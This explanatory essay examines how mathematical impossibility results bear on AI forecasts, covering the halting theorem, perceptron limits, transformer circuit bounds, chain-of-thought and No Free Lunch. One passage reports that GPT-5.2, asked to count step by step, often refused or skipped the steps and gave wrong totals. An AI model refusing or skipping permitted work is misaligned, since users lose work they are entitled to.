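# How forecasters should weigh mathematical impossibility arguments about AI

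## From a theorem to a claim about what AI can do

A limit result, also called an impossibility theorem or no-go theorem, is a theorem that a defined kind of machine cannot do a defined task under stated conditions. The first ones about computing machines date from the 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Since the 1960s, critics of AI have cited such theorems as evidence that machines will never learn language, do mathematics, work reliably or reach human-level intelligence.

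Forecasters have good reason to take these claims seriously. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability, and much of the evidence for one comes from extending a trend. A real limit on what AI can do would override any such trend. Engineers raised the efficiency of steam engines for generations, but anyone who extended that trend past the limit Sadi Carnot derived in 1824 would have been wrong. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) counts scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how language models improve with more data and computing power, among the hypotheses that the sceptics hope to refute or moderate.

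A theorem applies only to what fits its definitions. To reach a conclusion about what AI will or will not do, an impossibility argument therefore needs premises that connect the theorem to real AI. Most of the theorems are correct, so the weak point is usually the linking premise, the claim that real AI systems and tasks match the theorem's definitions. People who make these arguments seldom prove this premise and often leave it unstated.

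### Turing's halting theorem

Some programs finish and stop, while others run forever, sometimes because of a bug. A programmer would like a tool that can determine which kind any program is, but the British mathematician Alan Turing showed that no such tool can exist. To prove this for all machines, he first had to define what a machine is. His definition, now called a Turing machine, is a device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. This simple device can carry out any algorithm that a modern computer can.

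The usual modern version of the proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a program H. It reads the text of any program, together with an input for that program, and after a finite time it always gives the right answer: "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to build a second program, D. D reads the text of a program P and calls H to find out what P would do with its own text as input. Then D does the opposite. If the answer is "halts", D goes into an endless loop; if it is "runs forever", D stops.
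3. Run D on its own text. If H answers "halts", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D halts. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

Turing (1936) put it differently in *On Computable Numbers*. The phrase "halting problem" came into use only in the 1950s. He considered machines meant to print digits forever, and supposed that a test could identify the ones that never get stuck. He then described a machine that applies the test to every machine in numbered order and copies one digit from each machine that passes. When it eventually reaches its own number, it must copy the digit it is trying to work out, so it gets stuck, although the test was supposed to guarantee that it would not.

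The theorem shows that no single program can be right about every program. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, and Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about a program's behaviour. The result depends on the requirement to cover every program. For any finite list of programs, a correct table of answers exists, though finding it may be hard. If a proposed tool failed on only finitely many programs, adding such a table would make it right about all of them, which the theorem rules out. Every proposed tool must therefore fail on infinitely many programs, but these may all be programs that nobody would ever write.

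So the theorem still allows a tool to be right about most of the programs people write, to settle the question for whole families of programs, and to answer "unknown" when it can't decide. Turing noted in the same paper that one can often settle the question for particular classes of machines, and that people might calculate any given stretch of his uncomputable sequence, "but not by a uniform process".

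### What people have done in the room the theorem leaves

In 1962 Tibor Radó proposed the Busy Beaver game, which considers every two-symbol Turing machine with n states (roughly, n rows in its table of rules). Each machine starts on a blank tape, and S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that eventually halts. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because knowing S(n) would let someone decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it just past S(n) steps. Still, each individual value is a fixed number that somebody might prove.

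Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case of the Busy Beaver problem looked "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value in 1983, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value to be 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is. The computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Programs that each handle a large family of machines decided nearly all of them, and 13 needed individual proofs. Neither pessimistic forecast followed from the halting theorem, which does not show that the value for any particular number of states is unprovable.

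BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the six-state value as unsolved, and finding it would require settling a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard question about what happens when one repeats a simple arithmetic rule. Larger machines can encode famous mathematical problems directly. One with 744 states encodes the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeta function, so proving the hypothesis settles whether the machine halts. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, in 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean that passed several independent checks. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, also reported a human proof. One of the hardest individual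 halting questions anyone had written down now has an answer, which leaves Turing's theorem unchanged.

Ordinary software is much easier to analyze. In 2011, Moshe Vardi argued in Communications of the ACM, where he was editor-in-chief, that most real programs that terminate do so for rather simple reasons, because programmers almost never think up deep ones. He pointed to Terminator, a tool that had found subtle termination errors in Microsoft software, and urged his colleagues to give up their "unsolvability phobia".

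Language models can do some of this work too. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for software-checking tools. Unlike Turing's all-or-nothing standard, the competition's scoring allows a tool to answer "unknown", which earns zero points. A correct "terminates" earns two, and wrongly answering "terminates" for a program that can run forever loses 32. The researchers took ten answers per program from each model and recorded "unknown" where the verdicts conflicted. Scored this way, two 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have placed second and third, behind a specialised tool called PROTON. The models were weaker at proof. When they were asked to support a correct verdict of "runs forever" with formal evidence, a checker accepted the evidence only about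 41% of the time. Their scores also fell as programs grew longer.

### Problems that are solvable but too slow

Computability is the question of whether any program can do a task at all, given unlimited time and memory. Many of the limit results that people cite against AI are instead about how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Take a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices. A method whose steps grow as the square of the number of choices needs 10,000 steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A method that tries every combination needs 2^100 steps, which would take the same machine about 40 trillion years.

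Even if every known method for solving a problem is slow, someone may find a faster one. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every method of a given kind needs at least a certain amount of time, memory or data. For example, suppose someone wants to find one name in an alphabetical list of a million by asking yes-or-no questions. Nineteen questions have only 2^19, or 524,288, possible patterns of answers, too few to tell a million names apart, so every such method sometimes needs at least twenty questions. The proof is correct but applies only to methods that ask yes-or-no questions. A computer that calculates a storage address directly from the name usually finds the entry in a step or two.

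"Sometimes" matters in that example as well, because most lower bounds describe the hardest input of a given size, and typical inputs may be far easier. NP-hardness, the best-known hardness label, also describes the worst case. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The textbook example is satisfiability, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that meet a long list of conditions. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but most computer scientists believe that no fast method finds answers for all inputs. Nobody has proved this, so a theorem that assumes it gives a conditional lower bound, which holds only if the assumption is true. Vardi observed in the same editorial that industrial programs for satisfiability perform impressively on the instances that engineers meet.

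### The parts of an impossibility argument

Every impossibility argument has the same few parts, and it helps to write them out before judging the argument. The table lists them for a claim that people draw from Turing's theorem, that software can never check other software for endless loops.

| Part | In the halting theorem | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A rule-following tape machine with unlimited memory | A checking tool or language model on a real computer |
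| Task | Report whether a program halts | The same |
| Range of problems | Every possible program and input | Programs that people write |
| Standard of success | Always answers, never wrong | Few errors, "unknown" allowed |
| Resources | Unlimited time | Minutes, on a budget |
| Unproved assumption | None | None |
| Linking premise | Not part of the theorem | A useful checker must be right about every program |

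The claim fails on the range of problems and the standard of success. It does not fail on resources, because a problem that can't be solved in unlimited time can't be solved in minutes either. The mismatch in the first row doesn't undermine the claim either. Real computers have finite memory, and the halting question is decidable in principle for a finite machine, because a machine that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat itself forever. But a memory of only a million on-off components has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number about 300,000 digits long, so waiting for a repeat is not feasible. A forecaster who finds a gap between the theorem and the world therefore still has to check whether it changes the conclusion.

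A linking premise can also be sound without being proved. Turing argued that his tape machines capture computation in general because a human clerk working with pencil and paper takes in a limited number of symbols at a glance, has a limited number of states of mind, and proceeds by small steps that a machine could copy. He conceded that arguments of this sort are "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Ninety years later the premise looks very safe, partly because other definitions of an algorithm, developed independently, turned out to cover the same functions. Linking premises about AI seldom have such strong support.

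### Two ways of sorting the arguments

In a 2021 survey of impossibility results in AI, Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy grouped the theorems into five categories by the mechanism that produces the impossibility. Deduction covers results like Turing's, where assuming a solution leads to a contradiction. Indistinguishability covers cases where a machine cannot respond correctly to two different situations because they look identical to it. Induction concerns the limits of generalising from past data, tradeoffs concern desirable properties that no system can have together, and intractability concerns the amount of computation a problem requires. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems do not apply widely because they are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions. They also concluded that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, which does not mean ruling out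 security good enough to use.

Guerzhoy instead starts from the critics' arguments and sorts them by the kind of limit each one invokes. The first claim is that no machine can compute human-level language, and the second is that it is computable but intractable. The third is that a machine could produce it in reasonable time, but a language model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. The fourth is that a language model cannot even represent the required behaviour. The fifth is that language is not a computational process at all, so the idea of computing it is a category error. Guerzhoy splits each of the first two into "is" and "may be" versions, because asserting that language is uncomputable or intractable requires a proof, while saying that it may be is only a conjecture. The physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem falls under uncomputability, and the "stochastic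 parrots" comparison of language models to programs that stitch together likely word sequences falls under representation.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments amount to claims about learnability, including some that sound much stronger. One is Yann LeCun's complaint that language models lack a model of the world. Mathematicians have proved that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so the open question is whether training on text would ever produce a world model. The finding deserves some caution because Guerzhoy, as a rule, reads any claim that a model lacks some mechanism as a claim about learning, which puts more arguments in that category. The sample is also a set of prominent cases, not a systematic count.

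Still, if the finding is even roughly right, it matters for forecasting, because what a system can learn depends on its data, size and training method, and developers keep changing all three. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that no model trained purely on text would be able to complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, released the same year, could do it. Guerzhoy also judges that even the arguments precise enough to state mathematically are far from proven, usually because cognitive science cannot yet define the human ability in question, or because the available theorems cover the worst case but not the average case.

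## Limits proved for a simplified machine: perceptrons and transformers

Mathematicians have to simplify a neural network before they can prove anything about it. They may limit how many inputs each part receives, how many layers the network has, or how precisely it stores numbers. A theorem about the simplified network may no longer apply when engineers build one without those limits. This happened with perceptrons, the neural networks of the 1960s, and critics have since made similar arguments about transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

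### What Minsky and Papert proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958 as a machine that learns to recognise patterns. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes the Mark 1 version, which had a 20-by-20 grid of inputs, 512 intermediate units that each received signals from up to 40 inputs, and eight output units. The connections into the intermediate units were fixed, and learning adjusted only the weights, the numbers by which the machine multiplied each intermediate unit's signal before adding the signals up. An output unit fired if its total passed a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that his learning rule would find correct weights in a finite number of steps whenever they existed, but his proof did not establish which tasks had correct weights.

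Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, set out to answer it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked at MIT on a rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In their definition, a figure X is a set of black points on a grid, and each φ is a yes-or-no test on the figure, with the value 1 or 0. A perceptron answers "yes" exactly when

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

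where the α's are the weights and θ is the threshold. Without some limit on the tests this definition would be empty, because one of the tests could simply be the whole task. Minsky and Papert therefore limited what each test can see. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any of its tests depends on, and the order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can do it.

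Parity is the task of telling whether the number of black points is odd. Take two points, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 if black and 0 if white, and let each test see only one of them. The machine then compares w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with θ, and correct answers require four things:

- with no black points, 0 ≤ θ;
- with only the first point black, w₁ > θ;
- with only the second point black, w₂ > θ;
- with both black, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

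Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition, so no weights work. This two-point case is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function. A single test that uses both points can compute it, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one point is black and 0 otherwise.

With three points, tests that each cover at most two points are no longer enough to compute parity. Suppose some weights did work. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so relabelling the points would give another working machine, and averaging all the relabelled machines would give one too. The averaged machine's total depends only on k, the number of black points. One-point tests contribute an amount proportional to k, and two-point tests contribute one proportional to the number of black pairs, k(k−1)/2, so the total is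 a quadratic function of k. But the total has to be at or below the threshold when k is 0, above it at 1, at or below it at 2, and above it at 3. It would have to rise, fall and rise again, which is impossible because a quadratic changes direction only once. The same reasoning for n points shows that at least one test must cover all n of them.

Minsky and Papert also proved that the order of connectedness, the task of telling whether a figure is all in one piece, grows without limit as the grid grows. On a 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrap around, some tests must each look at many hundreds of points.

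A simpler proof covers perceptrons whose tests each cover only a small patch of the picture. It uses a long figure in two pieces, with ends too far apart for any one test to cover both. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. Suppose the perceptron classifies a figure as connected when its total exceeds θ. The original figure's total is S, the left change adds a, and the right change adds b. Correct answers require S ≤ θ, S + a > θ and S + b > θ, so a and b are both positive. Because no test covers both ends, making both changes gives a total of S + a + b, which is also above θ, so the perceptron wrongly classifies that figure as connected.

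These proofs hold for any learning rule and any training data, because they show that the right weights do not exist. Minsky and Papert also pointed out that an ordinary computer program, working through the picture one step at a time, needs very little memory to test for connectedness.

### A judgement about deeper networks

These limits were not a complete surprise to people who built perceptrons. Olazaran recounts that a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins had already used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer machines, and had noted that networks with more layers could represent any logical function. For XOR, one extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, is enough. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends a strong negative signal that keeps the output off. But nobody had a reliable rule for training networks with more than one layer of adjustable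 weights. Bernard Widrow told Olazaran that his group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

Minsky and Papert said little about networks with several trainable layers. Near the end of the book, they wrote that they saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over to such networks, and they encouraged other researchers to confirm or refute "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They offered no theorem to support this judgement. In a 1971 report to funders, they went a little further and wrote that they believed one type of two-layer machine could do little more than a low-order perceptron.

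Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were not worth pursuing. The theorems support only a narrow reading, that single-layer perceptrons cannot represent certain functions. Guerzhoy distinguishes this from a broad reading, that even networks with several layers cannot represent complex functions at any practical size.

Perceptron researchers objected at the time. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, argued in 1970 that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and tell whether it has an odd number of dots. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the simplest perceptron as the finished design, when Rosenblatt's group regarded it as a first step. Widrow considered the proofs good mathematics but "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks the Stanford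 group had been studying.

The dates in Olazaran's history don't fit the popular story that the book killed off funding for neural networks. Papert's *One AI or Many?* retells that story ironically as a fairy tale in which a jealous sister, symbolic AI, sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival so that she can keep the research funds of "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency. Widrow's group had moved on to adaptive filters for antennas and telephone lines by the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network and switched to symbolic AI and robotics around 1966. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. Growth in American science funding also slowed from about 1965, and an amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required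 research to show a direct military use.

Olazaran calls Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* the "last push" in a controversy that neural networks were already losing. The book may have had some influence before it appeared, since many of its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, and Minsky and Papert said they wanted to stop money and effort going into misleading work. Much of this evidence comes from interviews some twenty years later with people who had taken sides, but it supports Olazaran's main point that the theorems alone did not settle the matter. In a later article, Olazaran attributes the official reading of the book to symbolic AI becoming an established field with its own resources and authority.

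### How backpropagation changed the conclusion

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training hidden layers. Older units switched abruptly between 0 and 1, so a small change to a weight usually left the output unchanged and didn't show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation uses units whose output changes gradually. It runs an example forwards through the network and measures the error at the output. Then it works backwards, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, backpropagation has no general guarantee of finding correct weights, but it works well in practice, and small networks soon learned XOR and parity.

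The 1969 theorems remained true. One network computes the parity of n points with n hidden units. The first unit fires if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the signals of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. Every hidden unit is connected to all n points, as the theorem requires. Another design keeps every unit local but uses more layers. It computes XOR for pairs of points, then for pairs of the results, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 points. The theorem does not cover this design, because it no longer takes a single weighted vote over local tests.

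Minsky and Papert kept their view after backpropagation appeared. In the 1988 expanded edition, they wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969 and predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that backpropagation makes possible, would fail to scale up. All of today's leading language models are large multilayer networks trained this way. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That may be too strong, but a forecaster in 1969 who gave the remark as much weight as the theorems would have been badly wrong.

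### What one pass through a transformer can do

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position use information from earlier positions. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. A longer input requires more computation in each layer but doesn't add layers. A model with 50 layers therefore has only 50 rounds per forward pass in which one result can build on another, whether the input has ten tokens or a million.

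Theorists have turned this observation into theorems by simplifying the transformer in several ways. Michael Hahn's 2020 work used "hard attention", in which each attention unit takes information only from the position with the highest score. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) strengthened one of Hahn's theorems. It proved that fixing a small share of a long input can attract all the attention, so that each of the network's internal values depends on only a limited number of the remaining positions. The parity of the input still depends on every remaining position, so a hard-attention transformer can't compute it in one pass.

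Real transformers spread their attention over many positions. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more general bound in 2023, and *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes it as a starting point. The bound covers any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and stores each number in O(log n) bits, meaning that the number of bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input length n. A circuit in the class TC⁰ can compute anything that such a transformer computes in one pass. These circuits have a fixed depth, and their size grows no faster than some power of n. They are built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, each with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1.

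Majority gates can count, so TC⁰ includes parity, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem therefore doesn't rule it out. Hahn's theorem does, entirely because it idealises attention differently. Amiri and colleagues note that some theoretical versions of the transformer can represent parity, but that real ones consistently fail to learn it on long inputs unless they write out intermediate steps. So a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them.

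Merrill and Sabharwal's bound matters for tasks that seem to need many sequential steps, such as determining whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. Theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do this, but that belief depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The conclusion that one pass can't solve path-finding is therefore conditional, even though the bound itself is proved.

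### How writing intermediate steps lifts the limit

A language model can use many forward passes to reach an answer. It can first write a chain of thought, which is text that it reads back before answering, and each token of that text comes from a new pass that can use the results of earlier ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives the example of tracing chains of linked items. A transformer with a single layer can solve this task by writing out the steps, but if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, however large that number is, can reliably solve it in one step.

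With enough steps, a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. Each new token records the symbol the machine wrote in one step, the direction it moved and its new state. To produce the next token, the transformer uses these records to work out the machine's current position and find the last symbol written there. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a chain of at most t(n) tokens lets a transformer solve any problem that ordinary computation solves in t(n) steps, where n is the length of the input, according to the summary in *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026). Transformers with chains of polynomial length, meaning length bounded by some fixed power of n, can therefore solve every problem that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. They can't solve any others, because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in polynomial time. But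 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the length of its chain grows only with the logarithm of n.

These results describe what some setting of the weights could do, given a context window long enough to hold the chain. They don't show that a trained model will use its chain in this way. He and colleagues tested that by giving models a list of shuffles of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 shuffles, and asking for the one shuffle that has the same effect as the whole list. Guessing is right one time in 60. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no fixed number of passes does much better than guessing on long lists. They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 shuffles. Models that wrote down the running result after each shuffle got every length right. When the researchers erased the written steps before the answer, accuracy fell to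 chance. Models trained to answer directly did well only on short lists, though with more layers they could handle longer lists before failing.

The researchers also erased the chains of thought written by open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems in principle, so this is weaker evidence than the shuffle task. Still, it suggests that models rely heavily on the written steps to solve problems that people care about, and that a limit proved for one pass is a poor guide to what a model can do when it is free to write thousands of tokens.

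### The claim that AI agents must fail

In July 2025 Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin, a Stanford student, published *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka 2025). The paper presents an impossibility argument about language models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

1. A transformer that represents each token as a list of d numbers takes about N²·d operations to process an input of N tokens, whatever the input says. For example, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, always used 109,243,372,873 operations on an input of 17 tokens.
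2. Some tasks need more operations than that. Their examples include listing every string of a given length, multiplying large matrices, and checking that a route is the shortest for a travelling salesman.
3. A task that needs a certain number of steps can't be done correctly in fewer.
4. Therefore, by their Theorem 1, if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

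Sikka and Sikka cite the time-hierarchy theorem for their proof. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published this theorem, which states that computers can solve more problems when their time limit grows sufficiently faster with the size of the input, in 1965. Sikka and Sikka conclude from it that models will get wrong any task that needs more than O(N²·d) time, and they add as a corollary that agents can't check such tasks either.

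The time-hierarchy theorem is correct, and so is the third step. The argument fails because N²·d describes the computation needed to process the input once, while a model makes another pass for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka mention these passes but never multiply by the number of tokens. The measured figure is about 6.4 billion operations per token, or roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights. Writing 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 6.4 × 10¹³ operations, nearly 600 times the quoted figure, without counting the extra attention computation that a longer text requires. The prompt doesn't fix how many tokens the model will write, so the linking premise, that a model's total computation depends only on the length of its prompt, is false for any model that can reason at length.

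Theorem 1 also fails on small tasks. With a 17-token prompt, n is at most 16, and 16³ is 4,096. The small model performs about 27 million times that many operations before it writes anything. Statements like "O(n³)" describe how the number of steps grows for large n, so they can't show that a model must fail on every prompt of a given kind. Strictly, they also give only an upper limit, so a task that can be done in n³ steps may have a faster method, as matrix multiplication has had since 1969. Sikka and Sikka also mention a standard cubic-time method for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, but Michael Fredman published a slightly faster one in 1976.

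One of their examples fails for a simpler reason. They state that a model can't list every string of k tokens from a set of n, or work out how many there are. Listing the strings takes a very long time on any machine because the answer is so long. But the number of strings is just nᵏ, which a model can work out in a few lines.

Sikka and Sikka did consider reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. On whether such models escape the limit, they write, "Intuitively we don't believe they do", and give two reasons. The first is that the basic operation still has the same complexity. This is true of each pass, but the theorems on chain of thought show that many limited passes can together do what one pass can't. The second is that the token budget is much too small for many complex tasks, which they support with a 2025 Apple study in which reasoning models broke down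 on larger puzzles. This is a fair point about tasks whose required computation grows exponentially, but the budget depends on money and engineering, and no theorem fixes its size.

They also concede that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities". This undermines most of the conclusion about agents, since an agent that calls one model a hundred times does as much computation as a hundred models called once each. But according to work by He and colleagues, if each call is a single pass, the whole system is still a shallow circuit unless the number of calls grows with the problem.

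Tomlinson and colleagues show that premises like those of Sikka and Sikka do imply a limit, which is a minimum number of tokens a model must write to solve a task. Suppose every method for the task needs at least t(n) steps, and a forward pass takes about n² steps. A model that solved the task with fewer than about t(n)/n² tokens would be faster than any possible method, so it must write at least that many. For a task that needs n³ steps, the minimum is about n tokens, which is a modest requirement. Even this result has few uses, because mathematicians have proved hardly any lower bounds on the number of steps that specific problems need.

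Many agents can also write and run programs, which Sikka and Sikka leave out of their formal argument. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. A model that wrote out each one would need billions of tokens, but a model with access to a computer can write a few lines of code and get the answer in about a second. Programs can also check work. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to rely on a language model to confirm that the proof is right. Tools don't remove every limit, because a program that must try exponentially many combinations is still slow when a model writes it.

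The paper attracted little notice until Wired covered it in January 2026. The technology site Futurism then published a stronger claim in Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. Landymore wrote that models fail at a "pretty low" level of complexity, but the paper does not establish any such level for models that can write at length. Vishal Sikka had told Wired that there was "no way they can be reliable", but added in the same interview that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". Landymore included this qualification in the last lines of the article. It contradicts the headline, because agents normally have such components.

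### A limit that holds: the minimum length of reasoning

Some limits proved for simplified transformers also appear in real models, and the best examples concern how much a model has to write. Amiri and colleagues proved that to compute parity, a hard-attention transformer needs a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to the input. They proved similar bounds for multiplication, finding a median and path-finding. None of these results depends on an unproved conjecture. The team then trained ordinary transformers on parity with inputs of up to 500 digits. The full chain recorded, after each digit, whether the count of ones so far was odd or even. Models still succeeded when the chain kept only every second or third step, but they failed with much shorter chains. Meaningless dots helped far less than real steps, even when there were many more dots than digits.

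Tomlinson and colleagues obtained comparable results from a different simplification. They assume that when a transformer produces a token, the later part of the text can receive only a summary of *a* bits from any earlier part, plus the contents of *b* tokens that the model looks up directly. They call this limit the model's bandwidth. A summary of *a* bits can take only 2ᵃ values, so among more than 2ᵃ different beginnings, at least two must have the same summary. Tomlinson and colleagues construct these beginnings so that the direct look-ups don't distinguish them either, then add an ending that makes the correct answers differ. The model receives the same information in both cases and gives the same answer, so it is wrong in one of them. When the chain is short, they can make this happen at every step.

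In this way they proved that three tasks need chains at least proportional to the size of the input: majority (deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros), path-finding, and finding numbers that add up to a target. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on these tasks, with 500 examples at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect at every size, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly linearly, as the theory predicts. Limiting its written reasoning to 50 or 100 words reduced accuracy on the larger path-finding and number puzzles, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect scores even at the largest size.

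A model can fail at a task even when the bound allows it to succeed. When the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the ones step by step in its answer, it often refused or skipped the steps and gave a wrong total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 reasoning tokens on the largest majority problems and was still right only about three-quarters of the time.

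Theorists disagree about which tasks a transformer can do without a chain of thought, because their simplifications differ. The table compares the results for the three kinds of idealised transformer with tests on real ones.

| Task | Hard attention | O(log n)-bit precision (TC⁰) | Limited bandwidth | Real models without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Impossible | Not ruled out | Possible | Fail to learn it on long inputs |
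| Majority | Impossible | Not ruled out | Impossible | GPT-5.2 falls to guessing |
| Path-finding | Impossible | Impossible if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Impossible | GPT-5.2 falls to guessing |

The theorems' agreement on path-finding is better evidence about real models than any one theorem, because it doesn't depend on a single way of idealising attention. The limited-bandwidth theory predicted the failure on majority but the TC⁰ bound did not, so a forecaster who had read only the TC⁰ result would have had no warning of it.

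If the reasoning must grow in proportion to the input, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones, the total computation grows at least with the square of the input length. Any fixed cap on reasoning will also be too low once inputs are long enough, however cleverly developers compress the chain. A model with more bandwidth would need fewer tokens for an input of a given size, but the number would still grow in proportion to the input. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest getting around this with other architectures or better use of tools, and their theorems don't cover a model that can call a program, which for majority needs only one line of code to count the ones.

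## Limits proved over every problem or the worst one

The theorems about perceptrons and single forward passes apply only to particular kinds of machine. Other limit results apply to any machine, including designs nobody has thought of yet, which makes them attractive to critics of AI. Some of these results average a learner's success over every possible problem, while others concern only the hardest case. Applying them to real AI systems requires the linking premise that the problems those systems meet resemble the average of all possible problems, or the hardest ones.

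### Why no learner beats chance on average

The best-known averaging results are the No Free Lunch theorems. David Wolpert's 1996 versions are about learning from examples, and his 1997 versions with William Macready are about search, the task of finding the best option among many.

Suppose four inputs, A, B, C and D, each have a label of 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for assigning the labels. A learner sees the labels of A, B and C and has to predict the label of D. If all three are 1, two of the 16 rules fit, one that gives D a 1 and one that gives it a 0. A learner that expects the pattern to continue is right under only one of these rules, as is a learner that expects it to break. The same is true of each of the eight patterns the first three labels can form, so every possible predictor is right about D under exactly eight of the 16 rules.

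The counting works the same way for larger problems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with 19 inputs and 19 possible labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 has the label 4, 8 has the label 8, and 11 has the label 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible labels for 0, although most people would guess that 0 has the label 0. For example, the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18, fits all three observations but gives 0 the label 9.

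Experience with earlier problems doesn't help if every rule was equally likely in those problems too. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population in which each creature is born with one of the possible rules, and every rule is equally common. Each day the creatures face one new input, and only those that respond correctly survive. After three days every survivor has a perfect record, yet only one in 19 survives a new input on the fourth day, the same rate as chance. Selection improves on chance only if some rules were more common than others at the start.

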